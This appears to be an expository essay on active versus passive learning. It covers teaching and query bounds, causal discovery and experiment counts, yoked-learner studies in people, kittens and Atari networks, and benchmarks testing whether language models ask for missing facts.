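To teach the cut-off to within 0.001 grams, the teacher needs only a clear dose just below it and a red dose just above it, no more than 0.001 grams apart. Zhu (2012), in *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners*, uses the same problem to compare the three ways of learning. With n examples, the error is about 1/n for random data and about 1/2^n for a learner that chooses, while a teacher needs just two examples. For the two problems with doses, the numbers of labels that give at least a 95% chance of success are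 roughly:

| Problem | Random examples | Learner chooses | Teacher chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cut-off to within 0.001 grams | 1,500 | 10 | 2 |
| Find the right window out of 1,000 | 3,000 | 950 | 1 |

When the learner is looking for the window of red doses, choosing which doses to test only keeps it from testing the same place twice. A teacher can show it where the window is by pointing to a red dose.

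A teacher who knows the answer never needs to give more examples than the best questioner would ask for. She can work out which questions the questioner would ask and hand them over with their answers. For example, a reader given the answers for L*'s 11 sequences and the one counterexample can reconstruct the three-state lock without asking anything. The reader does the same computation as L*, so Kearns and Valiant's obstacle doesn't apply. It concerns random examples, and these were chosen to make the structure easy to find.

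A good teacher can also show which features matter. Suppose a mushroom is poisonous only if it has three particular features out of 100. The teacher first shows two poisonous mushrooms that share only those three features, which proves that none of the other 97 is needed. She then shows three harmless mushrooms, each lacking just one of the three features, which proves that all three are needed. She needs five examples in all. *Mixed Initiative Active Learning* gives the number for rules of this kind as min(r + 2, n + 1), where r is the number of features that matter and n is the total number of features. A learner that started with one poisonous mushroom and asked its own questions could find the three features by changing groups of features at a time, but would need about two dozen questions.

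Teaching also has limits. If the liquid never turns red at any dose, the teacher has to show a clear dose from each of the 1,000 windows to prove it. She also has to know which rules the learner is considering. Two doses on either side of a cut-off will mislead a learner who thinks there may be several, because they don't rule out another one elsewhere. A questioner knows its own uncertainty, but a teacher has to guess what a learner doesn't know, and a textbook author has to guess it for every reader at once.

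These results show that a learner can learn little from passive data when they are random but a lot when someone has chosen them well. A language model's pretraining text contains a good deal of both kinds, since people write some of it to explain things and much of it for other reasons.

### Causes that observation cannot separate

Even the best choice among observations can't always reveal causes. Suppose a factory records a machine's temperature, T, and how strongly it vibrates, V. Both follow a bell curve, also called a Gaussian distribution, and the engineers rescale them so that each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The correlation between them is 0.6. If heat causes the vibration, the machine might work like this:

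V = 0.6 × T + noise, where the noise is Gaussian with variance 0.64

If vibration causes the heat, it might work like this instead:

T = 0.6 × V + noise, where the noise is Gaussian with variance 0.64

In both cases, each variable has a variance of 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and the correlation is 0.6. When two variables are jointly Gaussian, their averages, variances and correlation determine everything about how they vary together. The two machines therefore produce data with the same distribution, and a learner cannot tell them apart from any number of observations.

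An intervention can show whether heat causes vibration or vibration causes heat. If an engineer repeatedly sets the temperature to 2, the vibration will average 1.2 if heat causes it and 0 if it doesn't. This one experiment settles the direction if nothing else affects both variables. If something else might, an average of 0 would also be consistent with a hidden common cause, and the engineer would have to set the vibration as well.

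### When observation is enough

Observation can still reveal the direction of a cause in special cases, such as when two unrelated causes share an effect. Suppose it rains on half of all days, a sprinkler runs on half of them regardless of the rain, and the grass is wet if either happens. Rain and the sprinkler are independent over all days, but they are related among days when the grass is wet, because if the sprinkler was off on such a day, it must have rained. If the wet grass had caused both, or had stood between them in a chain of causes, they would normally have been related over all days as well. This pattern therefore shows that rain and the sprinkler both cause the wet grass, as long as no hidden variable affects the result.

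The direction of causation can also show up in the data when the noise isn't Gaussian. Suppose T is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and V is T plus independent noise spread evenly over the same range. Then V varies over a range of the same width at every temperature. The range of T, however, depends on V. When V is 0, T can be anywhere between −1 and 1, but when V is 1.9, T must be between 0.9 and 1. If vibration caused the heat through a similar equation with independent noise, T would vary over a range of the same width at every level of vibration. Heat must therefore be the cause, provided that the relationship is linear and the noise is independent.

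The direction of causation can be identified even for Gaussian variables if the noise in each has the same variance. If T has a variance of 1 and V is 0.6 × T plus noise that also has a variance of 1, V has a variance of 1.36, so the variable with the lower variance is the cause. But the engineers would have to know beforehand that the noise was equal, and it would stop being equal if they changed the units of one variable. In all these cases, an assumption about how the data arise takes the place of an experiment.

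### How many experiments it takes

When observation isn't enough, a learner needs experiments. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2005) works out how many it needs for N variables, assuming no hidden common causes, no feedback loops and no bias in which cases the researchers see. An experiment here sets one or more variables at random and collects enough data to show exactly which variables are independent. Observing without intervening also counts as an experiment.

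Each pair of variables normally needs two tests. Suppose the researchers randomize X but not Y. If Y still varies with X, then X causes Y. If it doesn't, either the two have no direct link or Y causes X. The test can't detect Y's effect on X because randomizing X cuts off whatever normally influences it. To find out which is true, the researchers can randomize Y but not X, or leave both alone and see whether they vary together.

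If the researchers can randomize only one variable per experiment, they need N − 1 experiments in the worst case when there are more than two variables. Randomizing several at once is much more efficient, and eight variables then take four experiments instead of seven. The researchers number the variables from 0 to 7 in binary, from 000 to 111. In the first experiment they randomize every variable whose first digit is 1, and in the second and third they do the same for the second and third digits. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair of variables, at least one experiment randomizes one but not the other. The fourth experiment is an observation without intervention, which shows which pairs are linked.

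The general formula is log₂(N) + 1, with the logarithm rounded down. For 1,000 variables, that is 10 experiments instead of 999. If the researchers can randomize at most k variables at once, and k is less than half of N, they need

(N/k − 1) + (N/2k) × log₂(k)

experiments in the worst case. For 64 variables, this gives 19 experiments when they can randomize eight at a time, compared with 63 when they can randomize only one and seven when there is no limit.

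In the worst case, every pair of variables is linked. When there are fewer links, observation often settles the direction of some of them, as it did for the rain and the sprinkler, and researchers may need fewer experiments. The bounds also assume perfect data. Lampinen and colleagues' agent had five variables to investigate and could set one variable in each of five steps, one more than the four experiments the formula requires. But each step gave it a single noisy result instead of a full randomized experiment.

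### Who has to intervene

None of these bounds requires the learner to run the experiments itself. As with the barometer, somebody has to intervene, but the learner can read the results, as long as the record shows which variable the experimenter set.

The learner doesn't need to choose the experiments either, at least in the worst case. Eberhardt and colleagues note that when researchers randomize one variable at a time, even a strategy that adapts to earlier results can't guarantee success in fewer than N − 1 experiments. When they can randomize several at once, the numbering scheme achieves the minimum number of experiments with a plan written before the first one. Another team could therefore carry out the whole plan and send the learner the results.

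A learner looking for a cut-off needs to base each question on the previous answers, as binary search does, but one preparing for the worst possible causal structure does not. If the learner looking for a cut-off had to fix ten doses in advance, it could do no better than space them evenly, which would leave a gap of about 0.09 grams instead of 0.001. However, finding a cut-off requires only labels for the right doses, while finding the direction of a cause may require someone to intervene in the world.

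## Experiments on chosen and received data

The three-state lock showed that a reader who gets a good questioner's questions and answers can in theory work out whatever the questioner could. But real learners have different hunches and limited memories, so only experiments can show whether they learn as much from someone else's questions as from their own.

### Separating the choice from the data

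Suppose some students ask a computer for the examples they want, while others get random ones. If the first group learns more, it may simply have had better examples. A yoked comparison removes the difference in examples. The experimenter records everything one learner asks for and sees, then shows the same sequence to a second learner, who cannot change it.

If the chooser still learns more, it may be because the data address what she in particular doesn't know. Suppose she suspects that tall plants survive the winter and short ones die, so she asks about plants that differ in height but have similar leaves. Her partner suspects that leaf shape matters, but he sees hardly any variation in it, so he learns little about his idea. Alternatively, choosing itself may help, because deciding what to ask might make her think harder about the problem or remember the answer better, whatever the answer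 is.

Gureckis and Markant (2012), in *Self-Directed Learning*, warn that the second learner may also do worse for less interesting reasons. Having no control may distract him, he may fall behind because he doesn't know what is coming next, and he may lose interest because he has less to do. They describe an experiment by Sobel and Kushnir that addresses part of this problem. Adults had to work out how four colored lights were connected when switching on one could turn on others. People who designed their own tests learned the connections better than people who watched the same tests or carried them out by copying another person's choices. The copiers pressed buttons too, so physical activity alone can't explain why they learned less.

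### Two kittens in a carousel

The best-known experiment of this kind is Richard Held and Alan Hein's from 1963. They reared kittens in the dark and then put them in pairs into a lighted carousel. In each pair, one kitten walked freely while a mechanism carried the other along with it, so both received equivalent visual stimulation. Only the kittens that walked learned to guide their movements properly by sight.

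Held and Hein matched what the two kittens saw, but only the active kitten felt the steps that changed the view, so only it could learn which movement produced which change. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a kitten needs to connect its own movements with what it sees, but weaker evidence that it needs to choose what it sees, because the active kitten also had more information.

Later work also concentrated on movement. Hein's *Report of Progress and Proposed Studies* describes a fixed order of development, in which kittens can't learn to reach for things by sight until they can walk by sight. Hein then asked whether all these skills depend on eye movements. These questions about coordination have no obvious counterpart in a system that learns from text and has no body.

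### People who select and people who receive

In *Is it better to select or to receive?*, Markant and Gureckis (2014) asked why people might learn more from examples they select. Selecting might make people more motivated and attentive, or it might let them collect data that test their own hypotheses. Using models of how people test hypotheses, they showed that collecting such data could be enough by itself to make selecting better than watching another person select. In an experiment with yoked learners, they found that the advantage of selecting depended on the structure of the problem.

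MacDonald and Frank repeated that experiment online in *When does passive learning improve the effectiveness of active learning?* Participants saw drawings of television antennas that varied in size and angle, and had to learn which of two channels each antenna received. In the simpler version, only one of the two features mattered, so participants had to find its cut-off. Twenty-five people designed antennas and saw which channel each one received, while 27 saw random designs. Everyone had 96 training examples and classified 192 test antennas.

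The people who designed their own antennas were more accurate than the receivers, by an average of 0.73 standard deviations, compared with 0.47 in the original study. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly picked designer would outscore a randomly picked receiver about 70% of the time with the larger gap and 63% with the smaller one.

Random examples may just be worse than chosen ones, so MacDonald and Frank ran a second experiment with 196 people. Some of them, the yoked learners, saw exactly the antennas that other people had designed, and they still did worse than the designers. Across both experiments, designers who tested antennas closer to the cut-off classified more antennas correctly, as the theory of binary search would suggest, but only in the second block of trials.

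The harder version of the task helps to separate the two explanations, because the channel depended on a combination of size and angle, which doesn't match the hypotheses people tend to start with. If selecting helps by making people more attentive, it should help here too, but if it helps by letting people test their own hypotheses, it should help less. The original study found no advantage for selecting in this version, which favors the second explanation. But MacDonald and Frank did find one, which weakens that evidence.

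They also tested whether the order of training matters. Some of the 176 people received examples first and then designed their own, while others did the reverse. Those who received examples first improved more and designed more informative antennas. Two blocks of designing were only marginally better than one block of each. People seem to need some idea of the problem before they can ask good questions about it, and received examples can supply that idea. Language models also learn in this order, with pretraining before reinforcement learning, but an experiment on people designing antennas is weak evidence about language models.

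### When receiving is better

Gureckis and Markant describe a study by Xu and Tenenbaum in which children learned a new word from four example objects. For some children, a teacher picked out the objects and named them, while other children pointed to the same four objects and asked what they were called. The children who were taught by the teacher applied the word more narrowly afterwards.

This can be a sensible inference. Suppose half the balls in a bucket are red, and a teacher shows a child four red ones and calls them "daxes". The word might mean any ball or only a red one. If the teacher picks daxes at random and every ball is a dax, the chance that all four are red is 1/16. If only red balls are daxes, all four are certain to be red. The examples therefore favor the narrow meaning by 16 to 1. But if the child picked four red balls herself, she would hear "dax" four times under either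 meaning, so the answers would not help her decide between them.

People who control their own learning can also use that control badly. Gureckis and Markant report that people often prefer to study the same item repeatedly in one sitting, although spreading the repetitions out usually improves memory. A wrong idea about the problem can do more damage, because it leads the learner to collect unrepresentative data that may fail to correct the idea. Markant (2019) showed in *Effects of Biased Hypothesis Generation on Self-Directed Category Learning* that the way a task represents its features influences the hypotheses people form. He describes the evidence for self-directed learning in real-world subjects as mixed.

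### A carousel for neural networks

*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) adapted the kitten experiment for networks that play Atari video games. Such a network receives the screen image and estimates how much reward each possible action will eventually bring. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally a random one.

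Ostrovski and colleagues trained two networks, identical except for their random starting weights, on the same batches of recorded play in the same order. The active network produced all the recordings. The passive network played only in tests and never trained on those test games. Across 57 games, the passive network generally failed to learn adequately. Halfway through training, the two preferred different actions in more than 75% of situations on average.

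Suppose, for example, that at a certain point in a game, going left is worth 10 and going right is worth 2. The active network nearly always goes left, so the recordings contain few right turns. Both networks learn that left is worth 10, but the passive one wrongly estimates that right is worth 12. In its next test it goes right and gets 2. The active network could make the same mistake, but it would then go right in a game that it trains on, earn 2, and lower its estimate. The passive network doesn't train on its test games, so getting 2 there doesn't correct its estimate.

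Ostrovski and colleagues tested three possible causes:

- **Errors that feed on themselves.** These networks train partly toward their own earlier estimates, so one mistake can spread to others. When the passive network instead trained toward exactly the same numbers as the active one, it no longer overestimated actions by comparison. It still played much worse in all but the easiest games. This process therefore makes the problem worse but is not its main cause.
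- **Gaps in the data.** When the active network made more random moves, the passive one came closer to its level. Randomness in the game itself, which sometimes ignored an action and repeated the last one, made no substantial difference. That kind of randomness doesn't show the passive network actions that the active one rarely chooses.
- **Bad guesses about the gaps.** A neural network estimates the value of a rare action partly from what it has learned about common ones. When the passive network took all but its last layer from the active network and trained only that layer, it played as well as the active network. This suggests, though only indirectly, that freedom to generalize wrongly was part of the trouble.

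Ostrovski and colleagues copied a network that already played games well, froze the original, and trained the copy on the original's games. This data should have suited the copy, which started with the same weights as the original, but its play quickly got worse in all but the easiest games. Each update changed the copy slightly, and the frozen network's games did not show what those changes would lead to.

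The gap shrank substantially when 10% to 20% of the passive network's training data came from its own games, and it disappeared at 50%. Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that interaction is "for the most part necessary" for learning to act, as a way to correct the network's guesses.

The words "for the most part" matter because, in another test, the gap became much smaller and in some games vanished when the passive network learned to copy the active network's estimates directly. These estimates cover every action, including those the active network seldom takes, but the passive network still played none of the games it trained on. Ostrovski and colleagues also discuss strong results that Agarwal and colleagues obtained from fixed recordings of 200 million steps of play. The networks in the Ostrovski study drew on only the latest million steps, and giving the passive network more mostly slowed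 its decline rather than stopping it. Ostrovski and colleagues limit their conclusion to training without strong safeguards against this kind of error. Other researchers have developed such safeguards, for example by lowering a network's estimates for actions that are rare in its training data.

The result supports Silver and Sutton's case for learning from experience, but the active network practiced by playing for reward rather than by asking questions. Its data suited it because they recorded the consequences of its current mistakes.

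The result is also compatible with Lampinen and colleagues' success with passive training. Their agent copied an expert's next action and didn't have to estimate the value of the other actions. Passive learning is much easier when the record shows what to do than when the learner must estimate the value of actions nobody took.

### Earlier machines that asked

Researchers have also built systems that ask questions in words while they learn. The best-known of these systems predate today's language models, but they show which part of asking helps.

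In *Learning by Asking Questions* (2017), Misra, Girshick and colleagues gave a system computer-generated pictures of simple objects and let it choose what to ask about them. For each picture, the system generated 50 questions that it classed as relevant, tried to answer them, and sent one to a program that returned the correct answer. It then trained on that answer.

The system usually picked the question on which it expected to improve fastest, an idea close to Schmidhuber's reward for learning progress. It kept track of its accuracy for each possible answer and scored a question by

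Σ P(answer) × (accuracy now − accuracy 20 rounds ago) / accuracy now

Suppose the system's accuracy on "metal" has risen from 40% to 50%, while its accuracy on "rubber" has stayed at 80%. The improvement for "metal" is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and for "rubber" it is zero. If the system assigns an object a 75% probability of being metal and 25% of being rubber, the question scores 0.15. If it assigns rubber a probability of 100%, the question scores zero. Choosing questions this way led the system from easy questions to hard ones without instructions to do so. It matched the accuracy of ordinary training with 40% fewer samples.

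Misra and colleagues then ran something close to a yoked comparison. They trained a new network from scratch on the questions and answers the first one had collected, plus the small starter set both used. Although the new network had chosen none of the questions, it was slightly more accurate than the first. It may have benefited from more thorough training, since the first network made only one update per answer. Still, it did no worse for being passive, unlike the passive learners in the Atari games.

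The difference probably lies in the task. When a network answers a question about a picture, its answer doesn't affect which picture comes next, so a mistake loses only one point. In an Atari game, a wrong move leads to screens that the recordings may not include. Good questions gave the picture network good data, which another network could use equally well.

Misra and colleagues' question-answering program replied to every question, which people don't do. *Socially situated artificial intelligence enables learning from human interaction* (Krishna, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports an eight-month test of a system that asked Instagram users about their photographs. The system was rewarded both for asking about things its image model was unsure of and for asking questions people would answer. During 236,000 interactions, the share of questions that brought an informative reply rose from 22%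 to 33%. According to Stanford University's *Is This a Deer I See?*, the system's ability to recognize new visual information more than doubled.

Krishna and colleagues also ran versions with only one of the two goals. The version that aimed only to reduce its own uncertainty asked long, difficult questions, such as whether some tools were for a left-handed or a right-handed person, and people answered fewer of them over time. The version that aimed only to get replies got the most, but it settled on a small set of questions and soon stopped learning. These comparisons show that a question must be both informative and answerable, but they don't show how asking compares with receiving the same answers, because each version collected different data.

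*Ask Before You Act* (Murphy, Mosesov and colleagues, 2022), a smaller project, has the same limitation. An agent moving through a simple grid world could ask an all-knowing program yes-or-no questions, such as whether a red door was closed. This agent coped better with a new, harder environment than one that couldn't ask. But the program had information about objects the agent couldn't see, so the agent gained extra information as well as the freedom to choose its questions. An agent given the same facts without asking might have done just as well.

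### Learning from one's own attempts

Reinforcement learning now gives language models the kind of practice that helped the Atari networks. Suppose a model makes a sign error in 30% of its attempts at an algebra problem. Expert solutions don't contain the error, so a model that imitates them never sees it marked wrong. In reinforcement learning, the attempts that contain the error score zero. As that error becomes rarer, more of the low-scoring attempts will be ones with the model's remaining errors.

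These data address the mistakes this model makes. A second model that handles signs correctly but forgets units would learn less from the same scored attempts. This match between data and learner is the first of the two effects in a yoked comparison, and here it occurs without the model choosing any data.

An ordinary comparison between reinforcement learning and imitation can't isolate this effect, because the reinforcement-learning model both trains on its own attempts and learns from scores, including the scores of wrong answers. A yoked comparison would train a second copy of the model, with some different starting weights, on the first copy's attempts and scores. If the second copy did just as well, the scores would explain the gain. If it did worse, at least some of the gain would come from the match between the attempts and the model that made them. The Atari results suggest that this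 match could matter a lot, but those networks estimated the value of each action, and most language models train in other ways.

### Problems a system sets itself

Some recent systems also choose the problems they practice on. In Absolute Zero, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, a language model writes a short program and an input for it. An interpreter runs the program to get the correct output, which the model then tries to predict. In other problems, the model has to find an input that gives a known output or write a program that fits some examples. Reinforcement learning rewards the model both for solving problems correctly and for creating useful ones.

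A problem is useful if the model can solve it sometimes but not always. The reward for proposing one is zero if every attempt fails, and otherwise it is

reward = 1 − share of attempts that succeed

The reward is 0.75 if two of eight attempts succeed and zero if all eight do. This encourages the model to look for problems near the limit of its ability, much as Misra and colleagues' system looked for questions on which it was improving.

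The model writes both the problems and the solutions, but the interpreter checks them, much as proof-checking software did for AlphaProof. Medicine has no check as quick and exact.

R-Zero, which Huang and colleagues also introduced in 2025, uses two copies of a model, one to set problems and one to solve them. The solver attempts each problem several times, and the system treats its most common answer as correct. This works without an interpreter, but it can reinforce a mistake the solver makes often. Suppose the solver gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer otherwise. In a vote among nine independent attempts, the wrong answer will win about 73% of the time. When it wins, the system will reward the error, and further practice on similar problems will make it more common.

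Even with a reliable check, an improvement over the starting model wouldn't show that the system gained from setting its own problems, because it would also have had more practice and many verified answers. A fair baseline would train on the same number of verified problems from another source. A second baseline would train on the system's own problems, in the same order, without having written any of them. If that baseline did equally well, the benefit would come from the problems rather than from writing them, as it did with the pictures.

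### Necessity or efficiency

To show that choosing is necessary, an experiment would have to rule out every way of teaching a passive learner. A yoked comparison rules out only one, which is to give it another learner's data. This is an odd way to teach, because the other learner chose the data to answer its own questions. A passive learner that fails this way might still succeed with a better record or a teacher who knows its weaknesses. The passive Atari network, for example, did badly with recordings of play and much better when it could copy estimates for every action.

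How much a learner gains by choosing its own data depends on the task. The advantage was about half to three-quarters of a standard deviation for people who compared their own antennas with random ones. The network that asked about pictures needed 40% fewer samples. In many of the Atari games, a learner played well if it could choose its data and hardly learned at all otherwise. The advantage is largest when a learner's mistakes lead it into situations its data don't cover. It may disappear when each question is independent of the others and somebody has already collected good answers.

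The advantage therefore matters more for some uses of a language model than for others. A model that answers one exam question at a time is much like the picture network, and it may learn as well from a well-chosen fixed set of examples as from its own questions. A model that runs commands on a computer for hours is closer to the Atari player, since one wrong command can leave it with files and error messages that no expert's record contains. It needs practice on its own mistakes more than the exam model does, but a teacher who watched it work and corrected each mistake could provide that practice without the model having to ask.

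## Whether today's language models know what to ask

A model that works on a task for hours will eventually need a fact that nobody has given it. Tests on medical cases suggest that models often fail to request such facts, but these tests can't easily separate poor questions from poor answers. A model may guess the right treatment from half of a patient's record, or request everything it needs and still choose the wrong treatment. To measure the two skills separately, researchers need problems in which they know exactly which facts are missing.

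### Counting the missing facts

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* introduces MT-InfoSeek, a benchmark, or standard set of test problems, that meets this need. It contains 5,251 problems in logic, mathematics, biology, medicine and general knowledge.

In one of its examples, a player has to identify an animal and knows only that it can swim. It could be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. The player can ask whether it has gills, whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers. No two of these facts would tell all four animals apart, so the problem has three missing facts. The researchers call this number k, the size of the smallest set of facts that would settle the answer whatever those facts turned out to be.

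A player may need fewer than k questions to identify a particular animal. For the shark, the question about gills is enough. In the paper's example, the penguin takes all three questions, because the player has to rule out the fish, the mammal and the reptile. That is true if the player asks about feathers last, but a player who asked about them first would need only that question, since no other animal on the list has feathers.

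In the main test, the model either requests one fact per turn or stops and answers. The researchers record whether the answer is right and whether the facts the model has gathered determine the answer, which they call final sufficiency. A player who guesses "penguin" after learning only that the animal has no gills may be right without having gathered enough facts, while one who learns that it has feathers and says "turtle" has gathered enough but is wrong. The researchers also vary the hidden answer while keeping the starting information the same, so a model can't do well by always naming the most likely answer.

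### Too few questions

In a separate test, the researchers asked models how many facts a logic problem lacked. The models could choose a number from 0 to 4 or say that they weren't sure. They nearly always recognized that something was missing, classifying only 0.6% of the incomplete problems as complete. But when two facts were missing, they guessed too low more than four times as often as too high, although two of the options were lower and two were higher.

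The models also had trouble naming the missing facts. When two were missing, no model named exactly the right set in more than 40% of the problems, and when three were missing, none did so in more than 20%. Telling the models how many facts to name helped only modestly. Accuracy fell partly because the task gets harder as more facts are missing. A problem with 20 unknown facts has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible sets of three, so any solver would probably do worse with three missing than with two.

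The models solved the logic problems when the researchers gave them all the missing facts. When the models requested facts turn by turn, they often stopped before they had enough to determine the answer. Their failures on these problems therefore came from asking poor questions or too few, not from the reasoning that followed.

A bad first question did little harm if the next one was good. For 12 of 14 models, attempts in which only the second question requested a necessary fact ended with enough facts about as often as attempts in which the first question did, with a difference of no more than five percentage points. Across models, the correlation between the number of turns and ending with enough facts rose from 0.19 when one fact was missing to 0.66 when the most facts were missing. This doesn't prove that asking more would have helped the weaker models, because a model that is better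 at these problems may also ask more.

In the medical problems, the order of the questions also matters, because some make sense only after others. For a patient with pelvic pain, for example, the doctor needs to know whether the pain is acute or chronic before choosing an examination. Models were more accurate when they followed the right order, even among attempts that gathered every necessary fact. In one version, the models received the diagnostic guidelines word for word, so they mainly had to find the right path and follow it. Accuracy rose substantially but was still not perfect.

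*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* covers GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and several open models, with Gemini 3.1 Pro and a few others on only some of the tests. It appeared in August 2026, and models released since then may do better. The models in the study came close to solving the benchmark's original school mathematics problems, so the researchers had to write harder ones.

### Getting a fact and using it

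Failures on a second benchmark appear to have a different cause. *MIRA-Math* (Al Bateh and Saab, 2026) consists of 2,310 generated mathematics problems that each lack exactly one fact. For example, a model might see a rule for producing a sequence from its first two numbers, but only the first number. It has to ask for the second, and then calculate a later one. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, has the missing fact and gives it only if the request matches it. It refuses vague requests for help with the problem.

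Al Bateh and Saab sorted the results by where each attempt failed:

| Model | Never got the fact | Got it but answered wrongly | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 57.4% | 3.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 21.3% | 54.0% | 24.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 38.5% | 49.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 23.1% | 26.6% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.0% | 11.1% | 68.9% |
| Gemma 4 | 18.7% | 7.5% | 73.9% |

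Four of the six models failed mostly after they had received the fact. On the logic problems in MT-InfoSeek, by contrast, the models could already do the reasoning once they had the facts, so they could fail only in asking. The two most accurate models in the table, GPT-5.1 and Gemma 4, seldom made mistakes in the calculation, so their failures also came mostly from asking.

GPT-5.1, the newer model, was much better at mathematics than GPT-4o mini but about as likely to end the exchange without the fact it needed. Once it had the missing fact, GPT-5.1 solved 86% of the problems, while GPT-4o mini solved 31%. GPT-5.1 failed to get the fact in 20.0% of cases and GPT-4o mini in 21.3%.

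Some of those failures may have happened because the model holding the facts refused good requests. But if it refused all models equally often, refusals can explain at most the 12.6% that Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to get. When Al Bateh and Saab added four examples of good requests to the prompt, five of the six models answered fewer problems correctly, though for GPT-5.1 the difference was tiny.

MT-InfoSeek also contains a version of Twenty Questions in which models have trouble using the answers. The researchers gave several models the same questions and answers from finished games and asked each to name the hidden object. Stronger models named it more often. So even on one benchmark, models sometimes fail because of the questions they ask and sometimes because of how they use the answers.

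This makes older results harder to interpret. *From Passive to Active Reasoning* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents AR-Bench, in which models question murder suspects, ask yes-or-no questions about strange stories, and guess a four-digit number with no repeated digits. After each guess, the model learns how many digits are in the right place and how many belong elsewhere. If the number is 4719 and the guess is 4193, one digit is in place and two are misplaced. GPT-4o found only 35% of the numbers within 25 rounds. A simple program that always guesses a number consistent with all the replies so far normally needs fewer than ten rounds.

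That poor result could mean that GPT-4o chose uninformative guesses, or that it received enough information to identify the number but lost track of what the replies implied. Zhou and colleagues found both kinds of error across their games, including vague or repeated questions and misunderstood feedback. The strongest models they tested were GPT-4o and QwQ-32B, so the scores are out of date.

### Whether reasoning helps

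*Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira, 2026) tested whether models ask better questions when they reason before each reply. A model could ask up to 30 yes-or-no questions to identify one of the world's 40 most populous cities. In the harder version, it didn't see the list of cities. Qwen3-8B, a small open model whose reasoning users can switch on or off, won 94% of those games with reasoning and 8% without.

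The difference in the information it gathered was much smaller. Identifying one of 40 equally likely cities takes 5.32 bits. The model gathered all of them in about 16 questions with reasoning, and an average of 4.95 bits in almost 30 questions without it. Those 30 questions ruled out nearly every wrong city on the list, but the model couldn't see the list and rarely named the right one. Reasoning therefore made each question more informative and helped the model finish the game.

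Reasoning isn't indispensable even here. Llama 3.1 8B, an older model that replied without this extra reasoning, won 81% of the same games.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) conclude nearly the opposite in *Beyond Passive Critical Thinking*: longer reasoning can make models less likely to ask. They removed one fact from each of 1,368 school mathematics problems and told the models to request it if they could not answer. Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller relative of the model in the city game, asked in 1.75% of cases without reasoning and 0.66% with it. Both rates are so low that the difference means little. But they also describe faulty reasoning in which a model notes that a condition is missing, then speculates about it and answers anyway.

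The two findings are compatible because the models faced different decisions. In the city game, a model has to ask something every turn, so reasoning can only change which question it asks. In the mathematics problems, it has to decide whether to ask, and extra reasoning gives it more chances to settle on an assumption.

### Estimating what is left to find

Whether a model should ask again depends partly on how much information it thinks is still missing. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *SeekerGym*, using searches instead of questions to a person. A model reads the summary of a Wikipedia article and writes search queries to find the article's other passages. The best model found 42.5% of them, and the best result on survey papers about machine learning was 29.2%.

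Someone could learn a subject well without finding every section of one article, so these figures don't mean that the models missed more than half of what matters about it. The comparisons between versions are more useful. Qwen3-235B searched considerably better when it knew where something was missing. It found 41.0% of the Wikipedia passages when it could see the ones it had already found, and 57.6% when it saw those in their places in the article with the gaps marked.

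Kim and colleagues also had the models estimate what share of the passages they had found. The estimates were biased, and the bias differed from model to model, with larger reasoning models needing the least correction. This complicates the result from the logic problems, where the errors were mostly in one direction. A system that used its own estimate to decide when to stop searching could stop too early or too late, depending on the model.

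### Why models ask too little

Li and colleagues blame the training examples. Ambati, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Socratic Students*, point to what developers reward afterwards. They observe that the usual methods for refining a trained model mainly improve the style, tone and perceived quality of its replies, not its search for information.

Human ratings could also discourage questions. Suppose users request a report without specifying the format, and 70% of them want format A. Raters compare a finished report in format A with a question about the format. If raters prefer the report whenever it is in the format they wanted, they choose it 70% of the time, and training on these ratings teaches the model to guess. Asking would have given every user the right format one turn later, but the raters never see that turn.

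This explanation is plausible, but benchmarks can't confirm it, because they compare finished models that differ in many ways. A proper test would train copies of one model on different kinds of ratings. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Zhang and colleagues that suggests how to produce the better kind of ratings. Zhang and colleagues simulated users who meant different things by the same ambiguous question and let them answer the model's clarifying question. They then preferred the clarifying question that best helped the model recover what each user had meant.

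Automatic scoring can produce the same habit without human raters. If every practice problem is complete, asking for more information never improves a model's score. If some are incomplete but only the final answer counts, a guess still gets credit whenever it is right. A developer who wants a model to ask has to include problems where asking leads to a better score, and let the model see the reply before scoring its answer.

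Models' difficulty in naming the right set of three facts is a problem of reasoning, and rewards for answering quickly don't explain it. A model that readily asks questions could still fail to identify which facts a logic problem depends on.

### Training models to ask

Wang and colleagues changed the rewards directly. They trained models on a mixture of complete and incomplete school mathematics problems, with a simulated user who would supply a missing fact when asked. A correct final answer earned 1 point. Asking added 0.5 if a fact was missing and subtracted 0.5 if the problem was complete.

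Before training, Qwen3-1.7B with its reasoning switched on asked a question in 0.66% of the incomplete problems and solved 0.15%. After training, it asked in 97% and solved 74%. On complete problems, its accuracy fell slightly, from 87.8% to 85.8%, and it made an unnecessary request in about 6% of cases.

Training a model to ask questions was easier than training it to ask good ones. When Wang and colleagues added irrelevant details to the incomplete problems, the trained model still asked questions in 93% of them but solved only 41%. It may have asked for the wrong fact or misused the right one, and we can't tell which from the two percentages alone.

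*Socratic Students* instead rewards questions that help a model solve a problem. A small student model works on a problem that it usually can't solve but a larger teacher model can. At each turn, the student produces several questions, and the teacher answers each one without giving away the solution. After each answer, the student attempts the problem several times. The researchers then train the student to prefer the question that was followed by the most success, so nobody has to rate the questions.

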